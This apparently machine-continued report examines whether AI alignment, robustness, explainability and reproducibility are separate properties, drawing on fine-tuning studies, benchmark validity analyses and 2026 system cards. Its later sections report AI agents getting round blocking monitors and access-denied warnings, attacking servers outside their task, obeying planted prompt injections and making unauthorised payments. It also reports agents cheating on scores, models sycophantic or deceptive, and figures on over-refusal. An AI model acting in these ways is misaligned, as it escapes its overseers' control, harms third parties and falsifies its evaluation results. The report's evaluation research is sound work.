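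The effects depended on both the model and the subject. After healthcare training, Gemma-2 2B's truthfulness score fell from 0.531 to 0.462, and the share of harmful requests it didn't refuse rose from 1.5% to 11.8%. After legal training, Llama 3.2 1B's truthfulness score rose slightly, from 0.434 to 0.456, and the share of harmful requests it didn't refuse rose only from 8.5% to 10.2%. Across the two models that had already had safety training, that share rose by an average of 3.3 percentage points.

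An earlier version of this paper reported a much larger effect for Llama, putting the share after legal training at 70.2%. Its scoring program looked for phrases such as "I can't" but missed those typed with a curly apostrophe, so it counted many refusals as compliance. The corrected figures still measure only failures to refuse, which include irrelevant answers. Paramkusham had also not yet done formal significance tests.

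### Robustness and explainability

Training for one property can also affect a property that has nothing to do with values. Adversarial training, the main way to make a model resist small malicious changes to its input, chooses weights θ to minimise the average of

max L(θ; x′, y),

where L is the error and the maximum is over all inputs x′ within a certain distance of a training example x. The model thus learns from the worst version of each example.

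Cresswell describes how robustness and explainability can each undermine the other. Adversarial training changes which features a model relies on. In some kinds of data, robust features don't correspond to patterns that people recognise, so the model's behaviour becomes harder to explain and the explanations less accurate. Explanations also give attackers a new target. An attacker can alter an input so that the prediction stays the same but the explanation changes completely. In the benefits office, a slightly reworded application might still be refused, but the explanation might give the rent as the reason instead of the income. Attackers can also make a method such as LIME produce explanations that don't match what the model does.

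In image recognition, however, adversarial training often makes features easier for people to interpret, probably because a network that can't rely on imperceptible patterns has to use visible ones, such as the outline of an animal. There is less reason to expect this benefit with written claims, where a change as small as adding the word "not" can greatly change the meaning.

Other pairs of properties show similarly mixed results. Six common defences against adversarial attacks all made it easier to find out whether a particular person's record was in the training data. Methods that make a model fairer to different groups can protect against the standard form of this privacy attack, but they make the model more vulnerable to one that takes the groups into account. *From Interpretability to Control* cites research from 2024 which found that methods that improved either fairness or explainability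 didn't reliably improve the other.

Cresswell concludes from his examples that negative interactions are pervasive, but he deliberately looked for harm and mostly considered one technique for each property. He found a conflict in every pair of properties, so developers can't assume any pair is safe, but his examples don't show how often conflicts occur or whether they outweigh the benefits. His most relevant example for alignment is that fine-tuning a language model for alignment on one subject can undermine its existing safeguards and make it easier to jailbreak.

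### Is the preference data at fault?

One could reply that these faults come from the ratings, not from alignment. Li and colleagues point out that the makers of popular public preference datasets didn't explicitly consider the aspects of trustworthiness. If alignment means acting in line with everything people value, a model that has learned to agree with stereotypes has become less aligned in that respect, even if its developers call the training alignment. The same is true of a model that reverses a doctor's claim without saying so when the official wanted an accurate summary.

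Paramkusham's attempts to preserve safety support this reply. He trained each model on 10,000 preferred responses from the Anthropic dataset that Li and colleagues used, without any healthcare, legal or financial text. The share of harmful requests that Gemma-2 2B didn't refuse rose from 1.5% to 24.5%. TinyLlama had refused nothing at the start, and its share fell from 100% to 88%. The name "safety data" was misleading, because most of the preferred responses are helpful answers rather than refusals, and they taught the more cautious model to comply.

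Mixing such replies into the domain training also gave erratic results. In three runs that trained Gemma-2 2B on financial text and differed only in random seed, the share of requests the model did not refuse was 2%, 15% and 69.5%.

He also tried DPO, which had almost no effect on either measure. For one pair of answers, DPO minimises

−log σ(β[log(π(y₁ | x)/π₀(y₁ | x)) − log(π(y₂ | x)/π₀(y₂ | x))]),

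where y₁ is the preferred answer, y₂ is the rejected one, and σ turns the difference into a probability. If the model has learned nothing from the comparison, the difference is 0, σ gives one half, and the result is log 2, or about 0.693. The average stayed at about 0.693 throughout Paramkusham's training. His DPO runs therefore say little about the side effects of preference training, because hardly any preference training took place.

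The best test of the reply is to change the preferences but keep the method. Zahraei and colleagues suspected that the usual preference pairs treat a faithful summary of a harmful claim as the worse answer. They rebuilt the pairs so that the faithful summary counted as the better answer, and repeated only the DPO stage. The faithfulness gap fell from 21.6 to 10.7 points, which shows that the data caused much of the problem. Some of the remaining gap probably comes from the imitation stage, which already produces a gap of nearly 10 points in their training process.

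Removing the safety data worked far less well. The overall gap after DPO fell only from 21.8 to 20.2 points, while the average score on safety tests dropped from 80.1 to 48.4. Faithfulness improved by 7.5 points on documents about sensitive subjects but got slightly worse on factual and mathematical ones. Developers therefore seem to do better by correcting what the preferences reward than by leaving out a category of them.

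An instruction is an easier remedy, but a less predictable one. When Zahraei and colleagues explicitly told 15 models to report the source faithfully, most improved, but five got worse. Gemma-3 12B had often reported a claim accurately and then added a separate disclaimer. The instruction forbade adding any opinion, which ruled out the disclaimers that had let the model report the source faithfully while being honest about its disagreement.

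To improve the data, somebody has to know what is missing from it. Li and colleagues estimated how much each training example contributed to a change in bias, privacy or another property, and proposed that developers remove the most damaging examples. This helps with properties developers already measure. Raters are a weaker safeguard, because they can reward only what they notice. A rater who reads the assistant's summary without checking the doctor's letter may well prefer a smooth, reassuring version that reverses what the doctor wrote.

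### Training for several properties at once

In the example of the kind letters, suppose the supplier also pays raters to check accuracy, and an accurate letter earns 1 point as well. With β still at 0.5, the share of accurate letters rises to 93% instead of falling to 64%, and 84% of letters are kind instead of 88%. Accuracy fell in the earlier case because only kindness earned points, even though a letter could be both kind and accurate.

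Cresswell proposes the general form of this idea, multi-objective optimisation, in which developers look for changes that improve several properties together, but he leaves it for future work. The closest large experiment is *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), in which AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for training methods that would correct faults in small open models. An earlier agent, described in *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026), had reduced sycophancy, political bias and some jailbreaks in this way.

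The ten faults were sycophancy, jailbreaks, prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in a document), power seeking, deception, hallucination, social bias, privacy violations, reward hacking and concealing uncertainty. Bias and privacy violations count here as alignment failures to correct, whereas in the 2024 study both got worse as side effects of alignment training. Many lists would put jailbreaks and prompt injection under robustness.

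Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a method, trained the model for about 30 minutes and received a score from a separate evaluator. For each of three to five benchmarks b, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

closed(b) = (score after training − score before) / (1 − score before).

Chen and colleagues combined these shares with a geometric mean, which multiplies them and takes the root. If a method closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third, the ordinary average is 53%, but the geometric mean is 0, so an agent couldn't succeed by neglecting one benchmark. This guards against the drift that comes from rewarding a single measure. When their agents optimised only one benchmark, the improvement didn't generalise.

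For all ten faults, the highest-scoring method also improved the model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. Selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and in nearly all cases they reduced the fault in simulated conversations run with Petri, an open auditing tool. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, against 20% for human researchers. The comparison favours the agents because they could try again after each score, while the 28 researchers submitted ideas without seeing any results. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which will have scored well by luck. Chen and colleagues excluded the 2.4% of agents' runs in which they detected cheating, such as resubmitting an unchanged method to try for a luckier score.

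In further experiments, agents worked on all ten faults at once in two larger models, GLM-4-32B and Qwen2.5-72B, and had reduced all ten after a week. This is good evidence that less bias, fewer privacy violations and more resistance to attack can go together. It is weaker evidence about behaviour in real use than the tests on unseen benchmarks are, because the agents were optimising scores from Petri itself.

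Chen and colleagues' main check for side effects disqualified any method that clearly lowered the model's performance on tests of general knowledge, school mathematics or following instructions. The check affected the results. For three of the seven faults on which human researchers submitted ideas, no idea both passed the check and scored above zero.

A method could somewhat lower a model's score and still pass, because it failed only if the 95% confidence interval for the trained model's score lay entirely below the original model's interval. If a test had 500 questions and the original model got 60% right, the trained model would have to lose nearly nine percentage points to fail. Anthropic says the fixes work "without degrading capabilities", which is more than such a check can establish. Chen and colleagues write more cautiously that the methods "largely" preserve capabilities.

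The check also didn't disqualify a method that targeted deception but made the model more biased, or one that targeted jailbreaks but made the model's explanations less faithful. Only the joint experiments combined all ten faults in one score, and neither explainability nor reproducibility is among the ten. Cresswell advises practitioners to measure every other relevant aspect whenever they apply a technique to improve one. After retraining the assistant to write kinder letters, the office would therefore recheck whether the letters give the real grounds for each decision, how the assistant handles unusually worded claims, and whether it decides the same file the same way twice.

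## Do tests of these properties measure different things?

These rechecks help only if each test measures the property it is named after, which is called construct validity. Suppose the office buys a fairness test made up of tricky logic puzzles about claimants. An assistant that reasons badly will fail even if it treats everyone alike, and a prejudiced one may pass if it reasons well. Under the strict definition in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026), a test is valid only if the property exists and differences in it cause the differences in scores.

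Researchers can't observe a property like alignment directly and check a test against it, so they give many models several tests and look at which scores rise and fall together.

### Agreement between tests

Two tests of the same property should rank models in roughly the same order, and tests of different properties should agree less. Psychologists call these requirements convergent and discriminant validity. They measure agreement by a correlation, which is 1 if two sets of scores rise together perfectly, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one falls exactly as the other rises.

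Suppose the office has scored many benefits assistants on four tests. Two are robustness tests, which use reworded claims and blurred scans. The other two are alignment tests, which use files that look unlikely to be reviewed and instructions that hint at a tight budget. The correlations in this table are invented.

| | Reworded claims | Blurred scans | Unreviewed files | Tight budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
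| Reworded claims | 1 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Blurred scans | 0.8 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Unreviewed files | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Tight budget | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1 |

The tests do measure different things. Tests of the same property correlate at 0.8 (convergent validity), but a robustness test and an alignment test correlate at only 0.3 (discriminant validity).

With dozens of tests, such a table is too large to read, so researchers summarise it. Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of the scores on which the models differ most. In this example, the first component weights all four tests equally and accounts for (1 + 0.8 + 0.3 + 0.3)/4, or 60%, of the variance in the scores. The second is the robustness scores minus the alignment scores, and it accounts for (1 + 0.8 − 0.3 − 0.3)/4, or 30%. A single component can therefore account for 60% of the variance even when the tests clearly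 form two groups.

Factor analysis is a related method that treats each score as the result of a few unobserved factors:

x = λ₁F₁ + λ₂F₂ + … + e.

Here x is a model's score on one test, and each F is the model's level on one factor. The loadings λ measure how strongly the test depends on each factor, and e is the part of the score specific to that test, including luck. Researchers decide how many factors to keep and what to call them, so a name like "truthfulness" is their interpretation of the tests that load on that factor.

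### Safety scores that follow capability

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked whether safety tests measure anything that ordinary capability tests don't. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and language. The first principal component of these scores accounted for 70.8% of the variance, and they used each model's position on it as its capability score. Llama-3 70B scored 4.58, for example, and the much smaller Qwen-1.5 0.5B scored −7.56.

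They then correlated the models' capability ranking with their ranking on each safety test, scoring every test so that higher meant safer. For comparison, different capability tests correlated with each other at 0.675 on average. They treated any correlation below 0.4 as low.

| Safety test | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 0.822 |
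| ANLI | Answers language questions written to fool older models | 0.815 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.812 |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that a judge modelled on people's preferences rates highly | 0.787 |
| AdvGLUE | Copes with typos, paraphrases and irrelevant sentences | 0.655 |
| Chatbot Arena | Gives answers that users prefer | 0.621 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups alike in decisions such as loans | 0.332 |
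| Human-written jailbreaks | Resists them | −0.314 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Behaves ethically in text adventure games | −0.499 |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −0.668 |
| WMDP, biology | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.875 |

Scores on about half of the tests mostly rose with capability. A developer could therefore raise these scores just by training a larger model, and then advertise the result as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call "safetywashing". They also found it hard to predict which tests would follow capability.

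Tests that seem to measure the same property gave quite different results. Scores on ETHICS rose with capability and scores on MACHIAVELLI fell, which fits the earlier point that knowing what is wrong differs from being inclined to avoid it. On robustness tests, more capable models handled typos and paraphrases better but were slightly worse at resisting jailbreaks. Averaging AdvGLUE and a jailbreak test into one "robustness" score would therefore combine results that move in opposite directions.

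Ren and colleagues measured alignment with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena. Scores on both correlated highly with capability scores, so they concluded that alignment scores are much like capability scores. This is true of those two tests, because people prefer competent answers and a test of preferences therefore rewards competence. But the conclusion applies only to alignment in the sense of task reliability, since neither test could detect an assistant that applies the law only in files that officials read.

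The choice of formula can matter as much as the choice of questions. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. One common measure, the Brier score, can be split into two parts. For answers given with confidence c, of which a share p are right, it equals

(p − c)² + p(1 − p),

and lower is better. An assistant that is 60% confident and right 60% of the time scores 0 + 0.24 = 0.24. Another is 70% confident but right 90% of the time, and scores 0.04 + 0.09 = 0.13. The second assistant gets the better score although only the first one's confidence is accurate. Among chat models, the Brier score correlated with accuracy at 0.955, while a measure based on the calibration part alone correlated at 0.201.

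Several of the same researchers later built MASK, a benchmark meant to measure honesty separately from accuracy. A statement is accurate if it matches the facts and honest if it matches what the speaker believes. TruthfulQA can't distinguish the two because it checks answers only against the facts. MASK first uses neutral questions to find out what a model believes, then puts the model under pressure to state something else. Suppose one assistant has correct beliefs on 90 of 100 questions but contradicts its beliefs on 40, while another has correct beliefs on 60 and contradicts its beliefs on 10. The first is more accurate, but the second is more honest. *Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) reports that MASK showed no correlation between honesty and general capability.

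MASK is a good example for other alignment tests because it measures competence separately from honesty. Its weakness is that it infers a model's belief from the model's answer to a neutral question, so a model that also lied in that answer would appear honest but mistaken.

### One component for 37 behaviours

Petrova and Burden tested 24 models from nine developers, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, which newer models have since overtaken. They wrote or generated 904 scenarios covering 37 behaviours, which they grouped into honesty, safety, non-manipulation, robustness, corrigibility (accepting correction and shutdown) and scheming. Many scenarios put a model under pressure over several turns. In one, a user defends the faulty figures in a business plan by claiming experience at a start-up accelerator, and the model passes if it maintains its criticism. Claude Opus 4.5 judged every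 conversation on a scale from 1 to 5.

Models that did well on one behaviour usually did well on the others. The average correlation between two behaviours was 0.54, and the first principal component accounted for 60.2% of the variance, while the second accounted for 7.8%. Petrova and Burden compare this to the general factor that psychologists find in intelligence tests. They suggest that a few well-chosen behaviours could be tested instead of all of them, and that training on one might improve others.

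This result comes from a small sample. In random data of the same size, the largest component can account for about 14% of the variance by chance (5.34 out of 37 units, one for each behaviour), so a real second property that accounted for 7.8% would have been indistinguishable from noise. Petrova and Burden acknowledge that they had fewer models than behaviours and that other researchers need to repeat the analysis with more models.

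They also say that self-preservation, which had a slightly negative loading (−0.113), may be in tension with alignment in general. With 24 models, a value so close to zero could easily be due to chance.

The general component may partly reflect capability. Among the 19 models with a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many capability tests, the component and the index correlated at 0.72. Capability therefore statistically accounts for 52% of the variance in the component (the square of the correlation). This estimate is rough because there are so few models. The 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about 0.40 to 0.89, so the share could be anything from a sixth to over three quarters.

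Robustness, which in this study meant mostly resistance to jailbreaks and similar attacks, was the lowest category for 14 of the 24 models, including the top three. Claude 4.5 Sonnet averaged 4.88 on safety and 4.03 on robustness. This is consistent with the single component. If every model scored one point lower on robustness than on safety, the two scores would correlate perfectly even though every model was weaker on robustness. A correlation reflects how the models compare with each other, not how high their scores are, so an office that relied on one general score would miss a weakness that nearly all its candidates share.

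### Several factors in other tests

Later studies with more models found more than one factor. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, used a method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of each question along with the ability of each model. The chance that a model passes a question is

1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b))),

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a is how sharply the question separates weaker models from stronger ones. If a model's ability is one unit above the difficulty, it passes a sharp question (a = 2) 88% of the time and a blunt one (a = 0.5) 62% of the time.

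In a factor analysis of models' estimated abilities on eight safety benchmarks, one factor accounted for 47% of the variance, two for 69% and three for 77%. The analysis included the 134 models with complete results.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues called the largest group of tests "refusal strictness". HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which both contain harmful requests, correlated at 0.89. Both correlated at about −0.7 with OR-Bench-Hard, which contains harmless requests that look harmful and rewards answering them. Models that refuse harmful requests more often thus tend to refuse these harmless ones more often too. "Truthfulness" had almost no correlation with refusal strictness (0.01). "Contextual harm" correlated with it at 0.65, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether there are two factors or three.

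A plain average of the eight scores is therefore misleading. Five of the benchmarks reward refusing harmful requests, so a model that refused everything would get full marks on those five and average at least 62.5% overall. It would appear moderately safe even though it would be useless, like the assistant that refuses every claim.

HarmBench is not uniform either. Stewart and colleagues examined it as part of HELM Safety, a Stanford University leaderboard. They looked for a single tendency to refuse harmful requests, which they considered the most promising candidate for a measurable safety property. On three of the four relevant datasets, models passed 92% to 94% of items on average, so those datasets were no longer informative. On HarmBench, models passed 67% on average, which left enough variation to study.

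Researchers fitted statistical models with different numbers of abilities to the results of 81 language models on 398 items, and checked how well each predicted results that weren't used to fit it. The best model with a single ability had a prediction error (log-loss) of 0.322. Using separate abilities for direct requests, requests embedded in a longer scenario and requests for copyrighted text reduced the error to 0.258. Using seven abilities, one for each subject, gave 0.255, so the data are stronger evidence against a single ability than for any particular number of abilities.

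Results on copyrighted text differed most from the rest. Whether a model reproduces a song lyric depends partly on whether it memorised the lyric in training, which has little to do with whether it judges a request harmful. But when Stewart and colleagues removed the copyright items, separating direct from embedded requests still improved the predictions.

The single score also created apparent differences between companies. When Stewart and colleagues compared OpenAI and Anthropic models with the same overall refusal ability, the two companies' models had different chances of passing 13 items. When they instead matched the models on refusal ability for each kind of request, only one item still showed a difference. They warn that this doesn't rule out real differences between the companies on particular subjects.

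### Tests with the same name

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) made the broadest comparison in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, running 53 models on 56 benchmarks. They dropped eight benchmarks that were saturated or sensitive to how models formatted their answers, and grouped the rest by the concept each is supposed to measure.

Capability tests failed on discriminant validity. Scores on knowledge tests correlated with scores on reasoning tests about as strongly as scores on different reasoning tests correlated with one another, so "knowledge" and "reasoning" may not name distinguishable abilities. Safety tests had poor convergent validity, since correlations between two tests of refusal, or two tests of bias, were often close to zero and sometimes negative. Tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability tests than with one another,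 which is consistent with what Ren and colleagues had found two years earlier.

A test of bias may also measure reasoning ability. BBQ, a widely used bias test, describes a man and a woman who often go to the gym together and asks which of them is strong. The correct answer is that the description doesn't give enough information. A model may choose the man because of a stereotype, or because it can't tell that information is missing. Accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests, yet it is often the only measure of bias that companies report for a new model.

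In the fairness test in *DecodingTrust*, a model predicts from a person's race, sex, age and education whether they earn more than 50,000 dollars a year, and is penalised if its predictions differ between groups. A model whose predictions reflect existing inequality more accurately may therefore get a lower score. For the benefits office, this would be a poor test of whether an assistant applies the same income limit to everybody.

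How researchers score a test can affect its results more than what the test is about. Among tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, Desai and colleagues found that a shared scoring format predicted agreement between tests about twice as strongly as a shared concept (coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138). When they compared only tests that use a language model as judge with all the others, the effect of the concept disappeared. One multiple-choice refusal test produced a ranking of models closer to those from other multiple-choice tests than to those from refusal tests judged by a language model.

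Tests of AI agents, which take actions as well as answering questions, also rank models differently. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) compared 18 models on three such tests, and a different model came first on each. Llama-3.1-8B was the safest on AgentHarm, which tests whether agents will carry out harmful tasks. GPT-4.1-nano was best on InjecAgent, which tests whether agents resist instructions hidden in the material they process. o3-mini was best at recognising harmless records of agents' actions as harmless, one of the skills that R-Judge tests, while Llama-3.1-8B recognised only 4% of these records.

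Llama's success on AgentHarm may not be due to good values. The test gives an agent credit when it attempts a harmful task and fails, so a model can look safe because it is incompetent. R-Judge's main score, F1, has a similar flaw. It combines the share of unsafe records that a model identifies with the share of its warnings that are correct. Because 52.7% of the records are unsafe, a program that always answered "unsafe" would score 2 × 0.527/(1 + 0.527), or 0.690. Five of 21 real models scored lower, although all of them could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent.

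Two of the tests showed convergent validity. Safety on AgentHarm correlated at 0.72 with resistance to jailbreaks on a separate test, after Wang and colleagues controlled for the models' general knowledge. Both tests measure whether a model complies with harmful requests, so their scores should correlate, but the sample was only 19 models.

The same audit shows that correlations based on few models can be unreliable. With seven models, recognising harmless records and refusing harmful tasks seemed to conflict, with a correlation of −0.64, but with 18 models the correlation was 0.02. When Wang and colleagues drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in size, positive or negative.

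### How one factor and several can both be right

| Study | Models | What it compared | Scoring | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petrova and Burden | 24 | 37 behaviours | One language model judged everything | One component with 60.2% of the variance |
| Fonseca Rivera and colleagues | 134 | 8 benchmarks | Each benchmark's own method | Three factors with 77%, or one with 47% |
| Desai and colleagues | 53 | 48 benchmarks | Each benchmark's own method | Weak agreement between tests of the same safety concept |
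| Wang and colleagues | 18 | 3 agent benchmarks | Each benchmark's own method | Three different rankings |
| Stewart and colleagues | 81 | 398 items in one benchmark | Average of two language models | More than one ability |

The studies tested different behaviours. Factor analysis can find a trade-off only if the tests cover both sides of it. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues included a test of excessive refusal, and models that did better on it tended to do worse on the tests of harmful requests. None of Petrova and Burden's six categories covers excessive refusal, so a very cautious model could do well on many of their behaviours.

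Two studies found a strong negative correlation between refusal and over-refusal but described it differently. Desai and colleagues treat them as two concepts, while Fonseca Rivera and colleagues place them at opposite ends of one factor. The number of properties therefore depends partly on how researchers describe the same pattern.

Petrova and Burden also used a single judge for all 37 behaviours, which could raise the correlations between them. Suppose the judge favours polished writing, whatever the behaviour. If this preference causes as much variation in each score as the behaviour itself, the scores for two unrelated behaviours will correlate at 0.5, close to the average of 0.54 that Petrova and Burden found. The actual effect is probably smaller, because the judge's scores correlated at 0.84 with those of human raters on 50 scenarios, and a separate check found negligible favouritism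 towards Claude models. But the human raters might also prefer polished writing, and they hardly agreed with the judge on which specific faults the answers had.

Different scoring methods can also create factors. In the item-response study, a language model judged all four refusal-strictness benchmarks, the two contextual-harm benchmarks were the only ones scored by matching strings of text, and the two truthfulness benchmarks used smaller trained programs. Each of the three factors therefore has its own scoring method. Scoring can't explain everything, since a shared judge wouldn't make HarmBench and OR-Bench-Hard point in opposite directions. But the overlap is a reason to doubt the third factor, especially as a test of ordinary harmful requests (AdvBench) defines "contextual harm" and another (Do-Not-Answer) falls under "truthfulness".

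Differences between developers are another likely cause of a general component, because a company that spends a lot on safety usually works on many behaviours at once. Suppose a careful company has four models, one for each combination of 78 or 82 on robustness and 78 or 82 on alignment, and a careless company has four models with the same pattern of scores at 58 and 62. Robustness and alignment are then uncorrelated within each company, but their correlation across all eight models is 0.96.

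Petrova and Burden raise this possibility themselves. In their study, closed models averaged 4.05 and models with public weights averaged 3.41, a gap they attribute mainly to greater investment by the large laboratories. Wang and colleagues provide some evidence from within companies. For each of six developers with at least four models, they correlated general knowledge with two kinds of safety. Some correlations were positive and others negative, with averages of −0.14 for avoiding blackmail and leaks and 0.26 for resisting jailbreaks. Models from different developers differed considerably in safety even when their knowledge scores were similar.

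Whether tests appear to measure one thing or several also depends on the level of detail. Scores averaged over many scenarios can share a broad component even when a single benchmark mixes several abilities. Similarly, students who are good at mathematics are often good at languages, even though a mathematics exam can combine algebra with geometry. An office choosing a supplier may need both Petrova and Burden's average score and Stewart and colleagues' separate abilities, because they describe performance at different levels of detail.

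### Correlated properties can still be different

A correlation across the models that developers have chosen to build doesn't show what happens when somebody changes one of them. If the office's supplier stops training its assistant to resist forged documents, the assistant's robustness may fall while its aims stay the same, however closely the two correlate across the market. Training can also raise some of a model's scores and lower others, as the side effects of preference training show.

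An office could still use one property to predict another when it has no better evidence, but the prediction would be weak. At Petrova and Burden's average correlation of 0.54, a model's score on one behaviour accounts for 0.54², or 29%, of the variance in another. Such predictions are also least reliable in the cases that matter most, such as the cost-cutting assistant, which is robust but misaligned. A strong correlation among ordinary models would lead the office to expect that assistant to be aligned because it is robust.

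Low correlations also need careful interpretation, because random variation in scores weakens any correlation. If nearly every model passes a test, the small remaining differences may be mostly noise, so two tests of the same property can appear unrelated just because one has become too easy.

Weak agreement may also be natural for a property made up of several parts. Desai and colleagues give the example of the Apgar score, which doctors use to assess newborn babies by adding up scores for five signs that don't have to correlate. If alignment is like this, the total can be meaningful even when its parts correlate weakly, and the weak correlations are not a fault in the tests.

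Somebody then has to decide how much weight to give each part. The office might treat a leaked medical file as worse than a rude letter, but factor analysis cannot determine how much worse. Few existing tests help set these weights. Of the 210 safety benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed, only 36 distinguish degrees of harm, and 14 of those give a principled reason for their scale.

### Properties without comparable scores

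Of the four properties, only alignment and robustness have scores for many models, and both sets are incomplete. Alignment scores measure a model's behaviour in tests, not its aims, and robustness scores mostly measure resistance to attacks. Yu and colleagues found 170 safety benchmarks that covered known risks with predetermined triggers, but only five that covered well-documented machine learning failures that safety tests usually overlook, such as distribution shift. An office can easily find out how an assistant handles published jailbreaks, but probably not how it handles a change in circumstances such as a factory closure.

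Explainability is missing from these comparisons. Ren and colleagues left out transparency because it had no well-established benchmarks, and none of the five later studies has a category for it. The best candidate for an explainability score is how often a model's written reasoning acknowledges a hint that changed its answer, which Young measured for 12 open models. But his two ways of judging the same reasoning produce model rankings that correlate at only about 0.67, roughly the average Ren and colleagues found between different capability tests. The score would also cover only the faithfulness of written reasoning, which is one part of explainability.

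Reproducibility is easier to measure, at least for repeated answers. Larsen's measure is the share of harmful requests that a model sometimes refuses and sometimes helps with. He applied it to four chat models, but it would work for any. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues checked commercial services over time by asking 16 of them the same 500 questions a second time and comparing the answers with those they had stored. They correctly identified 13 of 14 distinct models this way, even though the services didn't repeat their own answers exactly. The office could use stored answers as a "fingerprint" to notice if its supplier had replaced the assistant without telling it.

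These measures cover only a finished model's answers. The other kinds of reproducibility have no comparable scores, because outsiders can't retrain a commercial system and whether a finding can be confirmed depends on the study.

Nobody can therefore yet fill in a correlation table for all four properties, so no data support a claim that they are statistically independent or that they are all one thing. In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed a suitable design, which measures every property by every method. With four properties and two methods, such as a language model as judge and an automatic check, there would be eight sets of scores and 28 correlations between them. Four correlations would be between two measurements of the same property, and those should be the highest. Twelve would be between different properties measured by the same method. If those twelve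 were higher than the four, as the results of Desai and colleagues suggest they might be, the scores would reflect the method more than the property.

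## Do developers and laws assess these properties separately?

OpenAI and Anthropic both reported alignment separately from resistance to misuse and attack when they released GPT-6 Astra (3 September 2026) and Claude Opus 5.5 (22 September 2026), but they sorted the tests differently.

The table compares OpenAI's safety overview and system card with Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 and the model's launch announcement, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026). The Opus 5.5 card refers to Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) for the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment.

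| Subject | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | What an outsider could repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Automated audit in thousands of simulated scenarios: Anthropic's best result so far | Tests of keeping to restrictions, honest reporting and avoiding unwanted actions: better than GPT-5.6 Sol | Similar scenarios, but not OpenAI's replay of its employees' tasks |
| Misuse | Harmful requests, under safeguards: broadly like Opus 5, with some declines | Jailbreaks, under robustness: more resistant than Sol | New attacks on the products, with the companies' filters on |
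| Prompt injection | Under agentic safety: similar to or better than Opus 5 on every reported test | Under robustness: estimated success of attacks over 15 attempts was 8.5%, against 27.0% for Sol | The outside company Gray Swan ran this OpenAI test; others would need its 1,810 attacks |
| Monitoring | Monitoring of internal use, in the Risk Report | Own heading: a model's reasoning reveals less than Sol's | Little without the model's full written reasoning |

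None of the seven points in OpenAI's overview concerns reproducibility or the explanations given to users. Monitoring is the closest to explainability, but it serves the company rather than the claimant.

Separate headings let readers see when a model has improved in one respect and got worse in another, which a rise in a single safety score could hide. Opus 5.5 did best on Anthropic's alignment audit, but in coding and computer tasks it refused malicious requests less often than any other model Anthropic compared. In longer conversations it handled biological weapons better than Opus 5, but surveillance and influence operations worse. Anthropic also warns that the model is more likely than earlier ones to follow some malicious instructions.

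### What counts as an alignment test

Many of OpenAI's alignment tests present the model with an obstacle or a temptation and count how often it does something it shouldn't.

| What counts as a failure | GPT-5.6 Sol (%) | GPT-6 Astra (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Trying to get round a second model that has just blocked an unsafe command | 5 | 0 |
| Trying to get round a warning, such as an access-denied message | 64 | 19 |
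| Attacking a server outside the task when the task itself is extremely hard | 55.4 | 0 |
| Following improper instructions found on a message board | 52 | 0 |
| Causing an unwanted outcome in office software, such as an unauthorised payment | 18.8 | 3.4 |

OpenAI built the first two tests after Astra's training had ended, so Astra can't have trained on them. They therefore test robustness as well as alignment, because they give some evidence that Astra's good behaviour carries over to new situations. The last row shows the models without a policy telling them when to ask for the user's approval. With the policy, which users get by default, the rates were 8.0% and 3.0%.

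OpenAI could also have reported the message-board test under robustness, where it reports other prompt injection results, because the instructions planted on the board are a form of prompt injection. On OpenAI's internal test of such attacks, resistance rose from 96.23%, apparently Sol's score, to 99.79%. Sol followed the board's instructions about half the time, which a reader who saw only the 96.23% figure wouldn't expect. The rates aren't directly comparable, because OpenAI repeatedly revised the board test to provoke the failure, but an office that looked only under "robustness" would have missed the worse result. Anthropic's headings overlap too, since it included resistance to misuse among the alignment measures in its card for an earlier model, Sonnet 5.

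The ranking of two models can also depend on who wrote the test. The UK's AI Security Institute placed Astra in simulated cybersecurity exercises where earlier attempts had failed and somebody seemed to have left internet access on by accident. Astra attacked outside open-source projects in 60 of 499 runs, but in only 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled out internet access more clearly. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the institute found Astra more likely than Sol to carry out such attacks. OpenAI's own test with the out-of-scope server had ranked the two models in the opposite order. Both tests measure whether a model stays within its task when a cyber exercise is too hard, so Astra is "better aligned than Sol" on OpenAI's tests but not on every reasonable test. The institute adds that Astra often considered that the exercise might be simulated,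 and it isn't yet clear how much this affected the attacks.

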